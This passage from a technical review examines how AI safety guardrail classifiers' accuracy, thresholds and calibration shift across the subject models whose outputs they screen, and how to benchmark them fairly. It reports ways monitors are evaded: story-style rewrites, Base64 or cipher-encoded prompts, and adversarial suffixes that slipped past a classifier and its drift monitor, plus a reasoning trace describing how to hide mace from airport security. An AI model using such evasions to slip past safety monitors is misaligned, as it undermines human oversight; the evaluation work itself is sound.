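| ShieldGemma 9B | Gemma 2 | 62.0 | 51.2 | +10.8 |
| Llama Guard | Llama 2 | 31.1 | 40.9 | −9.8 |

All eight guardrails built on Qwen models score at least as high on Qwen3's responses as on Gemma 4's, with a gap of at most 2.7 points. ShieldGemma, which is built on Gemma, does much worse on Gemma's responses. Guardrails in general are therefore unlikely to be more accurate on responses from the model family they were built on, though the Qwen guardrails may have a small advantage of this kind.

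The split shows that error rates depend on the subject model. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 have much higher F1 on Qwen3's responses than on the other family's, while Nemotron Safety Guard and the original Llama Guard have much lower F1. These differences are too large to be sampling noise if the 5,000 responses divide roughly evenly between the two families. Wu and colleagues don't report what share of each family's responses was unsafe. A difference in that share would change every guardrail's F1, but all in the same direction, so at least some of the differences must come from changes in recall or the false positive rate.

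The classifiers' ranking also changes. YuFeng-XGuard ranks first on both families, but Nemotron Safety Guard ranks ninth of 18 on Qwen3's responses and second on Gemma 4's. Differences in the prompts may explain part of this change. Wu and colleagues dropped more than a third of the generated outputs because a trace or a final response was missing, so the remaining prompts may differ between the two families.

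### The style of the response

Models asked the same thing can give equally harmful answers in different styles. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested how much style alone affects classifier accuracy. They took 100 human-labelled responses, half of them unsafe, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, as formal news and as a story. People who did not see the original labels then labelled the rewritten responses. Their labels matched the originals for 99% of the news versions and all of the list and story versions.

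The story style worsened the classifiers' performance most, raising the share of unsafe responses missed by 0.24 for the HarmBench classifier built on Llama 2, 0.20 for ShieldGemma and 0.10 for WildGuard. (The paper's text gives 0.12 for WildGuard, but its table shows a rise from 0.02 to 0.12.) The table gives the rates as counts, and its last column is Youden's J, or recall minus the false positive rate.

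| Judge | Unsafe responses missed, of 50 | Safe responses flagged, of 50 | Recall minus FPR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench-Llama | 6 → 18 | 11 → 7 | 66 → 50 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25 → 35 | 5 → 2 | 40 → 26 |
| WildGuard | 1 → 6 | 6 → 3 | 86 → 82 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 → 1 | 6 → 9 | 84 → 80 |

WildGuard, the HarmBench classifier and ShieldGemma flagged both harmful and harmless text less often when it was turned into a story, an effect similar to raising their thresholds. Llama Guard 3 flagged slightly more. WildGuard had five more misses but three fewer false alarms, so it lost little accuracy overall. The HarmBench classifier and ShieldGemma lost far more accuracy from extra misses than they gained from fewer false alarms.

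The samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the HarmBench classifier's twelve extra misses. If no response changed in the other direction, chance would produce a twelve-to-none split about one time in 2,000. WildGuard's five extra misses are much weaker evidence against chance.

These results also complicate the training-source explanation. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy fell the most when the style changed, even though it had supposedly benefited from varied training responses. Llama Guard 3 missed no more stories than originals, despite supposedly learning from Llama alone. Training on responses from many models doesn't necessarily expose a classifier to many styles.

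WildGuard was the most accurate judge in all four versions, followed by Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier and ShieldGemma. Style may have little effect on accuracy for ordinary chatbot answers. Bulleted lists, which many chatbots use heavily, raised every judge's accuracy by one or two points. News style lowered the HarmBench classifier's accuracy by five points and the other judges' by at most two. The story result matters more for a subject model that often complies with harmful role-play requests, since its unsafe answers are more likely to be fiction.

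### Reliance on the prompt

A guardrail that classifies a response partly by its prompt will make different errors on models that respond to the same prompts differently. The blank-response test by Liu and colleagues, described in the first section, shows this reliance on the prompt. Llama Guard 3 gave a blank response a "safe" probability of 16.4% on average after unsafe prompts, but 98.8% when the prompt was also blank.

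Blank responses are unrealistic inputs, though, and guardrails might behave unusually on them. *Safety Reconstructed* reports a more realistic version of the test, using 250 safe responses that contain text. The researchers paired each response first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompts, the share of responses flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 21 for Llama Guard 3, 13 for Llama Guard 4, and 6 for LLaDA-Guard, the guardrail that the paper introduces.

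Some reliance on the prompt is legitimate. "Yes, that should work" is harmless after a question about a cake recipe but not after one about a bomb, so the ideal increase in flagging after unsafe prompts may not be zero. But a guardrail can be accurate without a large increase. NVIDIA's NemoGuard, which has separate instructions for judging responses, flagged only 0.4 points more after unsafe prompts, and its average F1 across the paper's benchmarks (83.2%) was slightly higher than Qwen3Guard's (82.8%). ShieldGemma's increase was zero, but that is less impressive because a guardrail that flags very little has few verdicts to change. Two of the three ShieldGemma models in the paper had average F1 scores of only about 35%.

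Relying on the prompt reduces a guardrail's accuracy most when the subject model refuses often, because a refusal is a safe response to an unsafe prompt. Suppose a guardrail catches 90% of unsafe responses but wrongly flags 2% of safe responses to safe prompts and 33% of safe responses to unsafe prompts, a difference close to WildGuard's. Two models each receive 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts. Both answer all the safe prompts safely, but one refuses 90% of the unsafe prompts and the other refuses 20%. They comply with the rest.

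| | Model that refuses 90% | Model that refuses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses | 950 | 600 |
| Safe responses flagged | 159 | 43 |
| FPR | 17% | 7% |
| Unsafe responses caught | 45 of 50 | 360 of 400 |
| F1 | 36% | 90% |

The guardrail applies the same rules to both models, but its FPR more than doubles on the one that refuses more. Lower prevalence accounts for much of the fall in F1, which would still have dropped to 55% if the FPR had stayed at 7%. The other 20 points or so of the drop come from the extra false positives on refusals.

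Real guardrails may do better than this on refusals, which are usually easy to recognise. WildGuard's developers trained it to detect refusals as a separate task, and it tied for the highest F1 on Llama 2's responses in Liu and colleagues' table. *Safety Reconstructed* doesn't report how many of its 250 safe responses were refusals. Testing guardrails only on refusals from several subject models would show how large the effect is in practice.

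The rest of the prompt can also change a verdict. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, adding one Wikipedia passage to the prompt changed 12.4% of gpt-oss-20b's verdicts on responses, and adding eight changed 15.5%. With random passages instead of relevant ones, four of the five guardrails changed their verdicts less often, but only by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points. The effect also depends on which model wrote the response, and the paper describes the reason as an open problem.

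Encoded prompts cause a different failure. Some of the TRACE prompts hide their request in a cipher or in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Wu and colleagues report that YuFeng-XGuard has an F1 of 35.2% on final responses to these prompts, compared with 86.1% on all final responses. For Qwen3Guard's 8B version, the F1 is 5.7%, compared with 83.6%. The encoding may have removed a cue that the guardrails normally take from the prompt, or the responses may have been encoded too. Either way, the problem would affect some subject models more than others, because a model must decode the request before it can give a harmful answer.

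### Reasoning traces

Subject models also differ in whether they show their reasoning traces, which can be unsafe even when the final response is safe. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks how to hide mace from airport security. The model describes ways to conceal it in its trace, then refuses in its final response. If the service displays the trace, a guardrail that screens only the final response would miss the unsafe part.

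With the same prompts and nearly equal prevalence, guardrails score about four F1 points lower on traces than on final responses on average, but the gap varies widely between guardrails:

| Guardrail | F1 on final responses (%) | F1 on reasoning traces (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 86.1 | 84.3 | −1.9 |
| PolyGuard 8B | 84.2 | 82.6 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 83.6 | 75.7 | −7.9 |
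| gpt-oss-safeguard | 81.4 | 79.6 | −1.8 |
| WildGuard | 69.9 | 59.6 | −10.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.9 | 50.7 | −12.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.9 | 59.0 | +1.1 |

Qwen3Guard's 8B version ranks third of 18 on final responses but seventh on reasoning traces. An operator who chose it for its score on final responses might want a different guardrail for a model that displays its reasoning.

It isn't clear what makes traces harder to classify. They can be long, and a model may repeat a harmful request or consider how to fulfil it before deciding to refuse. Most guardrails were trained on prompts and final answers, so traces differ from their training data. The reference labels may also be less reliable for traces. Three language models assigned them by majority vote, and people relabelled only the cases where no model in the majority could quote a passage to support its verdict. If those models disagree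 more about traces than about answers, some apparent guardrail errors could be labelling mistakes.

A guardrail's accuracy on reasoning traces can also depend on which model wrote them. WildGuard's F1 was 66.8% on Gemma 4's traces and 55.7% on Qwen3's, a gap of 11 points, compared with 2.5 points on the two families' final responses. For YuFeng-XGuard's 8B version, the gap was only about two points on either kind of text. An operator who hides the traces avoids this variation, but one who displays them needs the guardrail's score on that model's traces as well as on its final responses.

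## Does a threshold set on one model's outputs work on another's?

A threshold set on one model's outputs often gives a different recall and false positive rate on another's. This can happen even when the guardrail ranks each model's responses perfectly, because the verdict depends on a response's score, not just its rank.

### The same order, different scores

In an invented example, a guardrail scores five unsafe and five safe responses from each of two subject models.

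| | Scores of unsafe responses | Scores of safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 |
| Model B | 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.88, 0.80 | 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.30, 0.20 |

Within each row, every unsafe response scores higher than every safe one, so AUROC and AUPRC are both 1 for each model. A threshold of 0.5 classifies all of A's responses correctly but flags three of B's five safe responses, an FPR of 60%. A threshold of 0.78 makes no errors on B but misses two of A's five unsafe responses. No single threshold classifies all 20 responses correctly, but the AUROC of the pooled responses is still 0.97, so that figure alone gives little sign of the problem.

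*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested one classifier, DonkeyRail, at a single threshold on email replies from two OpenAI models. DonkeyRail measures how much of a reply repeats earlier messages, which can be a sign that a malicious instruction is spreading. It is not a content guardrail. At a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flagged 36% of GPT-6 Luna's 192 legitimate replies and 51% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. Half of the tasks asked the model to quote a message or reuse it as a template, and DonkeyRail flagged every reply that did so correctly. Sol got more false alarms because it followed these instructions correctly 93 times out of 96, compared with 30 for Luna.

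A threshold set on a model's own outputs can still fail when the prompts change. Xiao also set a separate threshold for each model, using 192 other legitimate replies and allowing at most three false alarms. On replies to new requests, these thresholds produced 15 false alarms for Luna and 69 for Sol.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in detectors that use a model's internal activations to detect jailbreak prompts. They set each threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless prompts. On harmless prompts from real users, one detector, MTK, had a false positive rate of 11.6% with Llama 3's activations, 23.6% with Llama 2's, 25.2% with Vicuna's and 27.2% with Mistral's. These detectors classify prompts, so the figures don't measure how far an output guardrail's threshold would drift.

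### Calibration error by subject model

A guardrail is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Confidence here is the probability of whichever verdict the guardrail gives, so with two labels it runs from 50% to 100%. To calculate the expected calibration error, or ECE, a researcher sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

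ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a guardrail's verdicts fall into two bins. The first has 60 verdicts with an average confidence of 95%, and 85% of them are right. The second has 40 verdicts with an average confidence of 70%, and 75% of them are right. The guardrail's ECE is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 5% = 8%.

Liu and colleagues calculated ECE with 15 bins for the same nine guardrails and ten subject models as in their F1 table.

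| Guardrail | Lowest ECE (%) | Highest ECE (%) | Average over ten models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 10.5 (Llama 2) | 49.4 (Solar) | 31.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 5.8 (Qwen) | 39.4 (Zephyr) | 24.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 17.1 (Qwen) | 36.5 (Koala) | 27.8 |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.2 (Solar) | 40.8 (Llama 2) | 31.4 |
| Aegis Permissive | 17.4 (Qwen) | 36.3 (Starling) | 27.6 |
| HarmBench-Llama | 6.4 (Qwen) | 26.7 (Koala) | 20.1 |
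| HarmBench-Mistral | 3.0 (Qwen) | 30.1 (Solar) | 18.6 |
| MD-Judge | 14.4 (Qwen) | 26.2 (Koala) | 21.2 |
| WildGuard | 9.2 (Qwen) | 37.3 (Koala) | 19.8 |

A guardrail can have a low ECE and still miss unsafe responses. Llama Guard has its lowest ECE on Llama 2's responses, where it also has its lowest F1. This could happen if most of Llama 2's responses were safe, because a guardrail that confidently called nearly everything safe would usually be right. A high ECE can come from underconfidence as well as overconfidence. HarmBench-Mistral made no errors on Qwen's responses, so its ECE of 3.0% there means that its average confidence was 97%.

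The small subsets also inflate these ECE figures, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy add to the error in whichever direction they fall. A perfectly calibrated guardrail whose confidence was spread evenly from 50% to 100% would have an ECE of roughly 14% on 33 responses, the size of Zephyr's subset, and 10% on 69. Llama Guard's 39-point difference is too large to explain easily this way, but many of the smaller differences could be noise.

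Pooling responses from all the subject models can hide calibration error, because overconfidence on one model's responses can cancel underconfidence on another's. With the same bins, the pooled ECE cannot exceed the average of the models' separate ECEs, weighted by number of responses. Aegis Permissive's ECE is 12.1% on the full set but averages 27.6% over the ten models. HarmBench-Llama's pooled ECE exceeds that limit (27.1%, against an average of 20.1%). The few responses left out of the subsets could not plausibly explain the difference, so Liu and colleagues may have calculated the two figures differently.

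ECE values from different papers can't safely be compared either. Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 29.3% for Aegis Defensive on WildGuard's test responses, while Choi and colleagues report 8.0%. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports an average of 7.6% for an Aegis model across several benchmarks, lower than WildGuard's 9.2%, Llama Guard 3's 15.5% and ShieldGemma's 17.8%.

A change in the prevalence of unsafe responses is enough to spoil calibration, even if the guardrail scores safe and unsafe responses exactly as before. Suppose 80% of the Kimi-K2.5 responses that score 0.8 are unsafe, so the score is calibrated for that model. Kimi-K2.5 gave unsafe answers to 28.4% of the Chinese safety queries, and Qwen3.5 to 11.1%. The prior odds of an unsafe response are therefore about a third as high for Qwen3.5, so the odds at a score of 0.8 fall from 4:1 to 1.25:1, a probability of 56%. An operator who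 knew the new prevalence could correct for this, but *Safety Reconstructed* notes that it is often unknown, and uses a threshold of 0.5 throughout.

### Three ways to recalibrate

Liu and colleagues tested three methods that adjust a guardrail's probabilities without retraining it.

Temperature scaling divides the logits, the raw values behind the two probabilities, by a constant T. It needs labelled examples because the researcher chooses the T that makes their labels most probable. With T = 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, which helps if the guardrail is overconfident.

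Changing the temperature, however, doesn't move any score across 0.5 or alter the order of the scores, so F1 at a threshold of 0.5, AUROC and AUPRC stay the same. In the invented table, Model B's safe response with a score of 0.75 remains a false alarm at that threshold whatever the temperature. Verdicts at another threshold can change, but the operator could have made the same change by moving the threshold.

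Contextual calibration needs no labels. The researcher gives the guardrail a blank input and records its probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", then divides each real response's probabilities by those for the blank and rescales the results to add up to 1. This has the same effect on verdicts as moving the threshold from 0.5 to the blank's "unsafe" probability. For Llama Guard 3 that probability is 0.012, so after calibration it would flag any response whose original "unsafe" probability is higher.

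Contextual calibration often increases calibration error, which may be because some guardrails rate a blank input as very likely safe. It raised average expected calibration error (ECE) on responses by 7 to 22 points for the five guardrails that gave the blank a "safe" probability of at least 89%. For the other four, the change ranged from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 2.

Batch calibration replaces the blank with a batch of unlabelled responses from the setting where the guardrail will run. The researcher averages the guardrail's probabilities over the batch and divides each response's probabilities by those averages, which moves the threshold to the batch's mean score. On Model B that mean is 0.70, and false alarms fall from three to one. But the method works poorly if a model's responses are nearly all safe or nearly all unsafe. If the batch held only Model A's five safe responses, the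 mean would be 0.21, and batch calibration would flag two of them.

Liu and colleagues' results fit this account. Batch calibration lowered the ECE of all nine guardrails on Koala's responses, a little over half of which were unsafe. It raised the ECE of eight guardrails on Zephyr's responses, most of which were unsafe. On Llama 2, which probably gave few unsafe responses, it raised the ECE of all nine, from an average of 20.8% to 28.5%.

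The table gives averages over the nine guardrails, calculated from the published results.

| Method | What it needs | ECE on four response test sets (%) | ECE on the ten subject models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 21.3 | 24.8 |
| Temperature scaling | Labelled examples | 19.8 | 23.4 |
| Contextual calibration | A blank input | 26.4 | 30.3 |
| Batch calibration | Unlabelled responses | 21.4 | 25.3 |

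Temperature scaling helped most, though only by about 1.5 points. Liu and colleagues chose each temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts without responses, and found that one chosen on data closer to the test set worked better. Their single temperature did little to even out calibration across the subject models. After scaling, Llama Guard's expected calibration error (ECE) still ranged from 8.9% on Llama 2 to 46.9% on Solar.

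None of the three methods changes how a guardrail ranks a single model's responses. They can help with a misplaced threshold if the guardrail ranks a new model's responses well, but not if it confuses that model's safe and unsafe responses.

### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Operators often decide how many false alarms they can tolerate, then ask how many unsafe responses the guardrail will catch. To measure this, researchers can set the threshold so that the guardrail flags 1% of safe responses, then calculate the share of unsafe responses it catches. Choi and colleagues report this metric, recall at a 1% false positive rate (FPR), for ExpGuard and 11 other guardrails on their finance, medicine and law test.

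| Guardrail | F1 on responses (%) | Recall at 1% FPR (%) | Recall at 5% FPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 92.7 | 64.2 | 86.6 |
| Aegis Defensive | 87.2 | 34.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 84.2 | 48.1 | 65.1 |
| MD-Judge | 81.4 | 56.8 | 82.9 |
| WildGuard | 77.4 | 64.2 | 82.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75.3 | 14.0 | 24.4 |
| Aegis Permissive | 73.9 | 35.1 | 69.4 |
| BeaverDam | 70.3 | 39.6 | 65.6 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 68.5 | 4.7 | 32.4 |
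| HarmBench-Llama | 64.5 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Llama Guard | 46.5 | 35.0 | 67.5 |
| ShieldGemma | 9.3 | 36.3 | 58.5 |

The classifiers' rankings by F1 and by recall at a 1% false positive rate agree only moderately, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.5. Aegis Defensive drops from second by F1 to ninth by recall. At its default threshold, it catches 78% of unsafe responses but wrongly flags 9.4% of safe ones, and reducing those false alarms to 1% more than halves its recall. ShieldGemma rises from last to sixth. Its F1 is 9.3%, mostly because its default threshold is so high that it flags almost nothing. It ranks responses well enough to catch over a third of the unsafe ones at a lower threshold.

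These recalls depend on very few responses. The published error rates imply that the test has 204 safe responses in finance, 187 in medicine and 124 in law, so a 1% limit allows two false alarms in finance and one in each of the others, and one oddly scored safe response can change the result a lot. The overall figures are averages across the three fields, and each field's threshold was chosen on the test responses themselves. An operator who reuses a threshold on a new field or a new subject model has no guarantee of a 1% FPR. Choi and colleagues' test cannot show how far the FPR would be from 1%, because its compliant answers seem to come from a single model.

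Some guardrails leave little room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes one that reasons before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores are almost exactly 0 or 1. At a 1% false positive rate, it keeps only about a tenth of its recall. The paper's guardrail without reasoning has an expected calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduces to 1.5%.

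### Noticing a change without labels

When an operator replaces the subject model, new scores arrive immediately but reference labels may take weeks. A monitor can compare the new scores with the old ones in the meantime. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested one based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic:

D = max over s of |F_new(s) − F_old(s)|

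Here F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. The monitor keeps a fixed sample of old scores, recalculates D over a sliding window of the latest 100 or 200 scores, and raises an alarm when D passes a limit. To set the limit, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams in which nothing changed and took the 97th percentile of the streams' highest D values.

The main experiment used Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two smaller classifiers. Each received 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 mostly harmful ones, such as paraphrased requests or known jailbreaks. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised its first alarm after this change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every run, so the failures were all false alarms. On unchanged streams, the false alarm rate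 ranged from 2% to 9.5% depending on the classifier. For one classifier, it rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on ordinary traffic that included code and creative writing.

Leong tested prompts rather than responses from a replaced model, and replacing the model would probably cause a subtler change. If only prevalence changes, D equals that change multiplied by the largest difference between recall and FPR that the guardrail achieves at any threshold. If that difference is 0.80, moving from Qwen3.5 to Kimi-K2.5 would give a D of about 0.14. Two samples of 100 scores from the same model differ by more than 0.19 about one time in twenty, so a window of 100 would usually miss the change. An operator who knows the date of the replacement can compare far larger samples, and with 1,000 scores on each side, chance differences rarely exceed 0.06.

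An alarm does not show whether the guardrail has become less accurate. Suppose a guardrail with a recall of 90% flags 18.8% of the old model's responses and 32.7% of the new one's. At least two explanations fit:

| | Old model | New model, if only prevalence rose | New model, if only FPR rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses (%) | 11.1 | 28.4 | 11.1 |
| Recall (%) | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| FPR (%) | 10 | 10 | 25.6 |
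| Responses flagged (%) | 18.8 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Precision (%) | 53 | 78 | 30 |

The guardrail's flags are much more trustworthy in one case than in the other. The two cases could also have identical score distributions, in which case no test that uses only the scores could tell them apart. Leong similarly notes that the experiment measures how well the monitor detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

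The absence of an alarm is not reassuring either. Leong also streamed 22 harmful prompts with suffixes optimised to fool one of the small classifiers. Most got scores close to those of harmless prompts, and the monitor on that classifier missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

After an alarm, Leong's system tries to adjust using conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single verdict. The system uses labelled examples to set the probability below which it rules out a label, aiming to keep the true label in the set 90% of the time. It abstains unless exactly one label remains. Because the old examples may not resemble the new data, Leong used a second classifier, trained to tell old inputs from new ones, to give more weight to the old examples that did resemble it.

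For three of the four safety classifiers, that second classifier separated old examples from new ones perfectly, so every old example got the minimum weight and the adjustment had almost no effect. Compressing the inputs' internal representations to 32 dimensions fixed this in one test with real jailbreaks. The share of sets containing the true label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not repeat the test on other kinds of change. The old examples were also all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so these figures don't measure how well the method would handle two subject models that each produce both harmless and harmful outputs.

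Another approach is to estimate directly whether each verdict is right. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained separate models to do this for three guardrails, using 12 labelled datasets at a time and testing on a thirteenth. The estimates were useful for ranking verdicts by reliability. With the best model for gpt-oss-safeguard, the fifth of verdicts rated most reliable were right about 37 percentage points more often than the fifth rated least reliable. But even the best-calibrated estimates had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 21%, and Faulkner and colleagues advise against using them to measure a guardrail's overall accuracy. An operator could still use the ranking to decide which of a new model's responses people should label first.

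## How should guardrails be compared when the subject model may change?

A fair comparison must have every guardrail judge several models' answers to the same prompts and report the results separately for each model. The comparisons developers are most likely to consult don't do this. Some test only prompts, and the others pool the responses or divide them by topic or dataset.

### What current comparisons test

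GuardBench does test responses, but it gives each guardrail a single F1 for more than 33,000 English exchanges from several datasets, with no breakdown by subject model. The top five guardrails on these responses score between 85.3% and 86.2%. The F1 of one of them, MD-Judge, varied by 37 points between subject models in Liu and colleagues' table, so the five could easily rank differently on any one model.

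A guardrail's score on responses can also come from testing it on a single, outdated model. One of the public datasets that Choi and colleagues use to test guardrails on responses is *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Alpaca-7B, an early chat model whose answers averaged 61 words, generated all 30,207 responses in the dataset's smaller version, so a guardrail's F1 on that version measures how well it screens Alpaca-7B.

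Two other comparisons test no responses. Harsh and colleagues list this as a limitation of their May 2026 evaluation of 14 guardrails. Some of their unsafe items come from BeaverTails, which labels each question and its answer as a pair. If the guardrails saw only the question, the test would penalize them for passing a harmless question that had received an unsafe answer.

The other is Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, made in partnership with NVIDIA, which sells guardrails and has several in the comparison. Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently. It tested guardrails on 7,232 prompts from three datasets. One dataset, WildGuardTest, also includes labelled responses, but Artificial Analysis did not score them.

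Some researchers break their results down, but not by subject model. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark separate from the guardrail called PolyGuard, reports F1 for 19 guardrails in eight domains. The 8B version of Llama Guard 3 scored 81.6% on cybersecurity but 13.8% on code generation. Language models with few safety restrictions wrote the benchmark's unsafe examples to break particular rules, so they may not resemble what a deployed chatbot produces.

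### Why a stable ranking may not transfer

*Safety-Flag* (September 2026) ranks five general-purpose language models, prompted to act as safety classifiers, on about 200 items from each of seven datasets. Gemma-2-9B comes first and Llama-3.1-8B last. The paper also tests whether this ranking is stable. With 100 randomly chosen items per dataset, the order by F1 was the same in all 200 draws, and with 50 it was the same in 92% of them. Removing any one dataset also left the order unchanged.

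Neither drawing smaller samples nor removing a dataset changes the subject model. Smaller samples come from the same pool of text, so they test only whether the ranking depends on which items the researchers drew. Removing a dataset changes the mix of topics and labelling rules, but most of the seven datasets contain prompts, statements or descriptions of actions. BeaverTails is the only one made up entirely of prompts paired with responses, and removing it takes Alpaca-7B's answers out of the test without adding another model's.

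The five classifiers also differ from their neighbours in the ranking by 3 to 20 points of F1, so small disturbances were unlikely to reverse their order. Guardrails one point apart could fail the same checks.

### A crossed test

A test that allows for a change of subject model would go as follows:

1. Give every subject model the same prompts, with the same settings.
2. Run every guardrail on every response, keeping each guardrail's instructions and threshold fixed.
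3. Remove any model names from the responses, shuffle them, and have people label them without knowing which model wrote which.
4. Calculate each guardrail's recall and FPR on each subject model.
5. Recalculate F1 at one prevalence for all the subject models.
6. Rank the guardrails on each subject model and measure how well the rankings agree, for example with Kendall's W.
7. Estimate the uncertainty in every figure by resampling whole prompts.

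If every model receives the same prompts, differences in guardrail accuracy can't be due to some models receiving harder requests, as they could be in Liu and colleagues' table. Keeping the guardrail's instructions fixed also matters because its accuracy can depend on them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested five guardrails with seven instruction templates each. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point across the templates, but that of the 2B version of ShieldGemma ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%.

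The last step accounts for the fact that answers to the same prompt are not independent. A request disguised as fiction may get a story from all four subject models, and a guardrail that misses one story will probably miss the others. Suppose a guardrail judges four models' answers to 1,000 prompts, and its errors on answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. Its average error rate can then be estimated from the 4,000 answers only as precisely as from 1,600 independent ones.

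To resample, a researcher randomly draws as many prompts as the original test had, with replacement, and keeps all of each prompt's responses, labels and verdicts with it. The researcher recalculates the results, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the values as the interval. The same samples show how often one guardrail beats another on a given subject model, which may be more useful than W to a developer choosing between them.

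Prompts can also be related. The 9,415 queries in C-SafeQA, the Chinese dataset by Yang and colleagues, all derive from 269 points in a safety policy. For this dataset, the researcher should resample the points, keeping each point's queries together, because 21 disguised versions of one question are not independent tests.

C-SafeQA's records have most of what this test needs, but its published scores pool the subject models. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* also has an almost complete grid of responses, with only 181 of 54,360 missing because the queries were too long for the model. Almost none of these responses have reference labels, so the grid can show where guardrails change their verdicts but not which verdicts are correct.

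### Separating prevalence from error rates

Recalculating F1 at a common prevalence separates the part of a difference between two subject models that is due to prevalence from the rest. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019) give a simple way to do this in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*. They were monitoring a fraud detector whose AUPRC fell over time while fraud became rarer, and they couldn't tell from AUPRC alone whether the detector had got worse.

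Their method multiplies the number of false positives by a weight. If p is the measured prevalence and p₀ the common one,

w = p(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p))

The researcher then calculates precision and F1 as usual, with w × FP in place of FP. Any difference that remains at the common prevalence comes from error rates, and the rest of the original difference comes from prevalence.

In the following example, the prevalences are those of Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5 in C-SafeQA, and the error rates are invented.

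| | Kimi-K2.5 | Qwen3.5 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (%) | 28.4 | 11.1 | |
| Recall (%) | 90 | 80 | −10 |
| FPR (%) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| F1 at each model's own prevalence (%) | 83.7 | 61.4 | −22.2 |
| F1 at 28.4% for both (%) | 83.7 | 78.0 | −5.7 |

On Qwen3.5 the weight is 0.313, so 889 false positives per 10,000 responses count as 278. Of the 22-point fall in F1, about 6 points come from lower recall and 16.5 from lower prevalence. This split depends slightly on the prevalence assumed for both models. At 11.1%, lower recall would account for 5.1 points.

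The part of an F1 difference that comes from error rates can even have the opposite sign to the whole difference. In *MultiBreak*, Llama Guard had an F1 of 88% on Qwen3-8B's responses and 83% on Gemini-2.5-flash-lite's, but 94% of Qwen3-8B's responses were unsafe, against 70% of Gemini's. If 70% of Qwen3-8B's responses had been unsafe and Llama Guard's error rates had stayed the same, its F1 on them would have been about 79%. Llama Guard therefore seems to do worse on Qwen3-8B's responses, though the estimate of its false positive rate there uses only nine safe responses.

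Prevalence can also account for a large difference in F1. Harsh and colleagues relabelled part of their test set using several cut-offs for toxicity. Qwen3Guard's F1 was 0.819 with the cut-off that made 90.6% of all items unsafe and 0.494 with the one that made 24.5% unsafe. If both scores are recalculated at 54.7%, the prevalence at the default cut-off, they become 0.74 and 0.77. The labels changed here, not the subject model, but a developer who saw only the original scores would have been misled in the same way.

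The same weight works for AUPRC if the researcher applies it at every threshold. For either score, the common prevalence should be close to the one the operator expects. Siblini and colleagues recalculated precision-based scores at 50% prevalence on four datasets with fewer than 1% positive examples. The resulting classifier rankings were closer to AUROC's than to those from the original scores.

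### How many responses are enough?

The number of unsafe responses usually limits the test. To estimate a recall r to within d either way, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / d²

unsafe responses. For a recall of 0.80 and a margin of 4 points, n is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0016, or about 384. Dividing by prevalence gives the number of responses that people must label for each subject model.

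| Prevalence | Responses to label |
|---|---|
| 28.43% (Kimi-K2.5) | about 1,350 |
| 11.06% (Qwen3.5) | about 3,470 |
| 0.93% | about 41,000 |

The FPR usually needs less attention. The 3,470 responses from Qwen3.5 would include nearly 3,100 safe ones, enough to measure an FPR of 10% to within about one percentage point.

Comparing a guardrail's recall on two subject models takes more data than measuring it on one. With 384 unsafe responses from each model, the margin of error on the difference in recall is about 5.7 points, and narrowing it to 4 points would take 768 from each. Comparing two guardrails on the same subject model takes less data because they judge the same responses. If their verdicts differ on 10% of the 384 responses, the margin of error on the difference in their recall is about 3 points.

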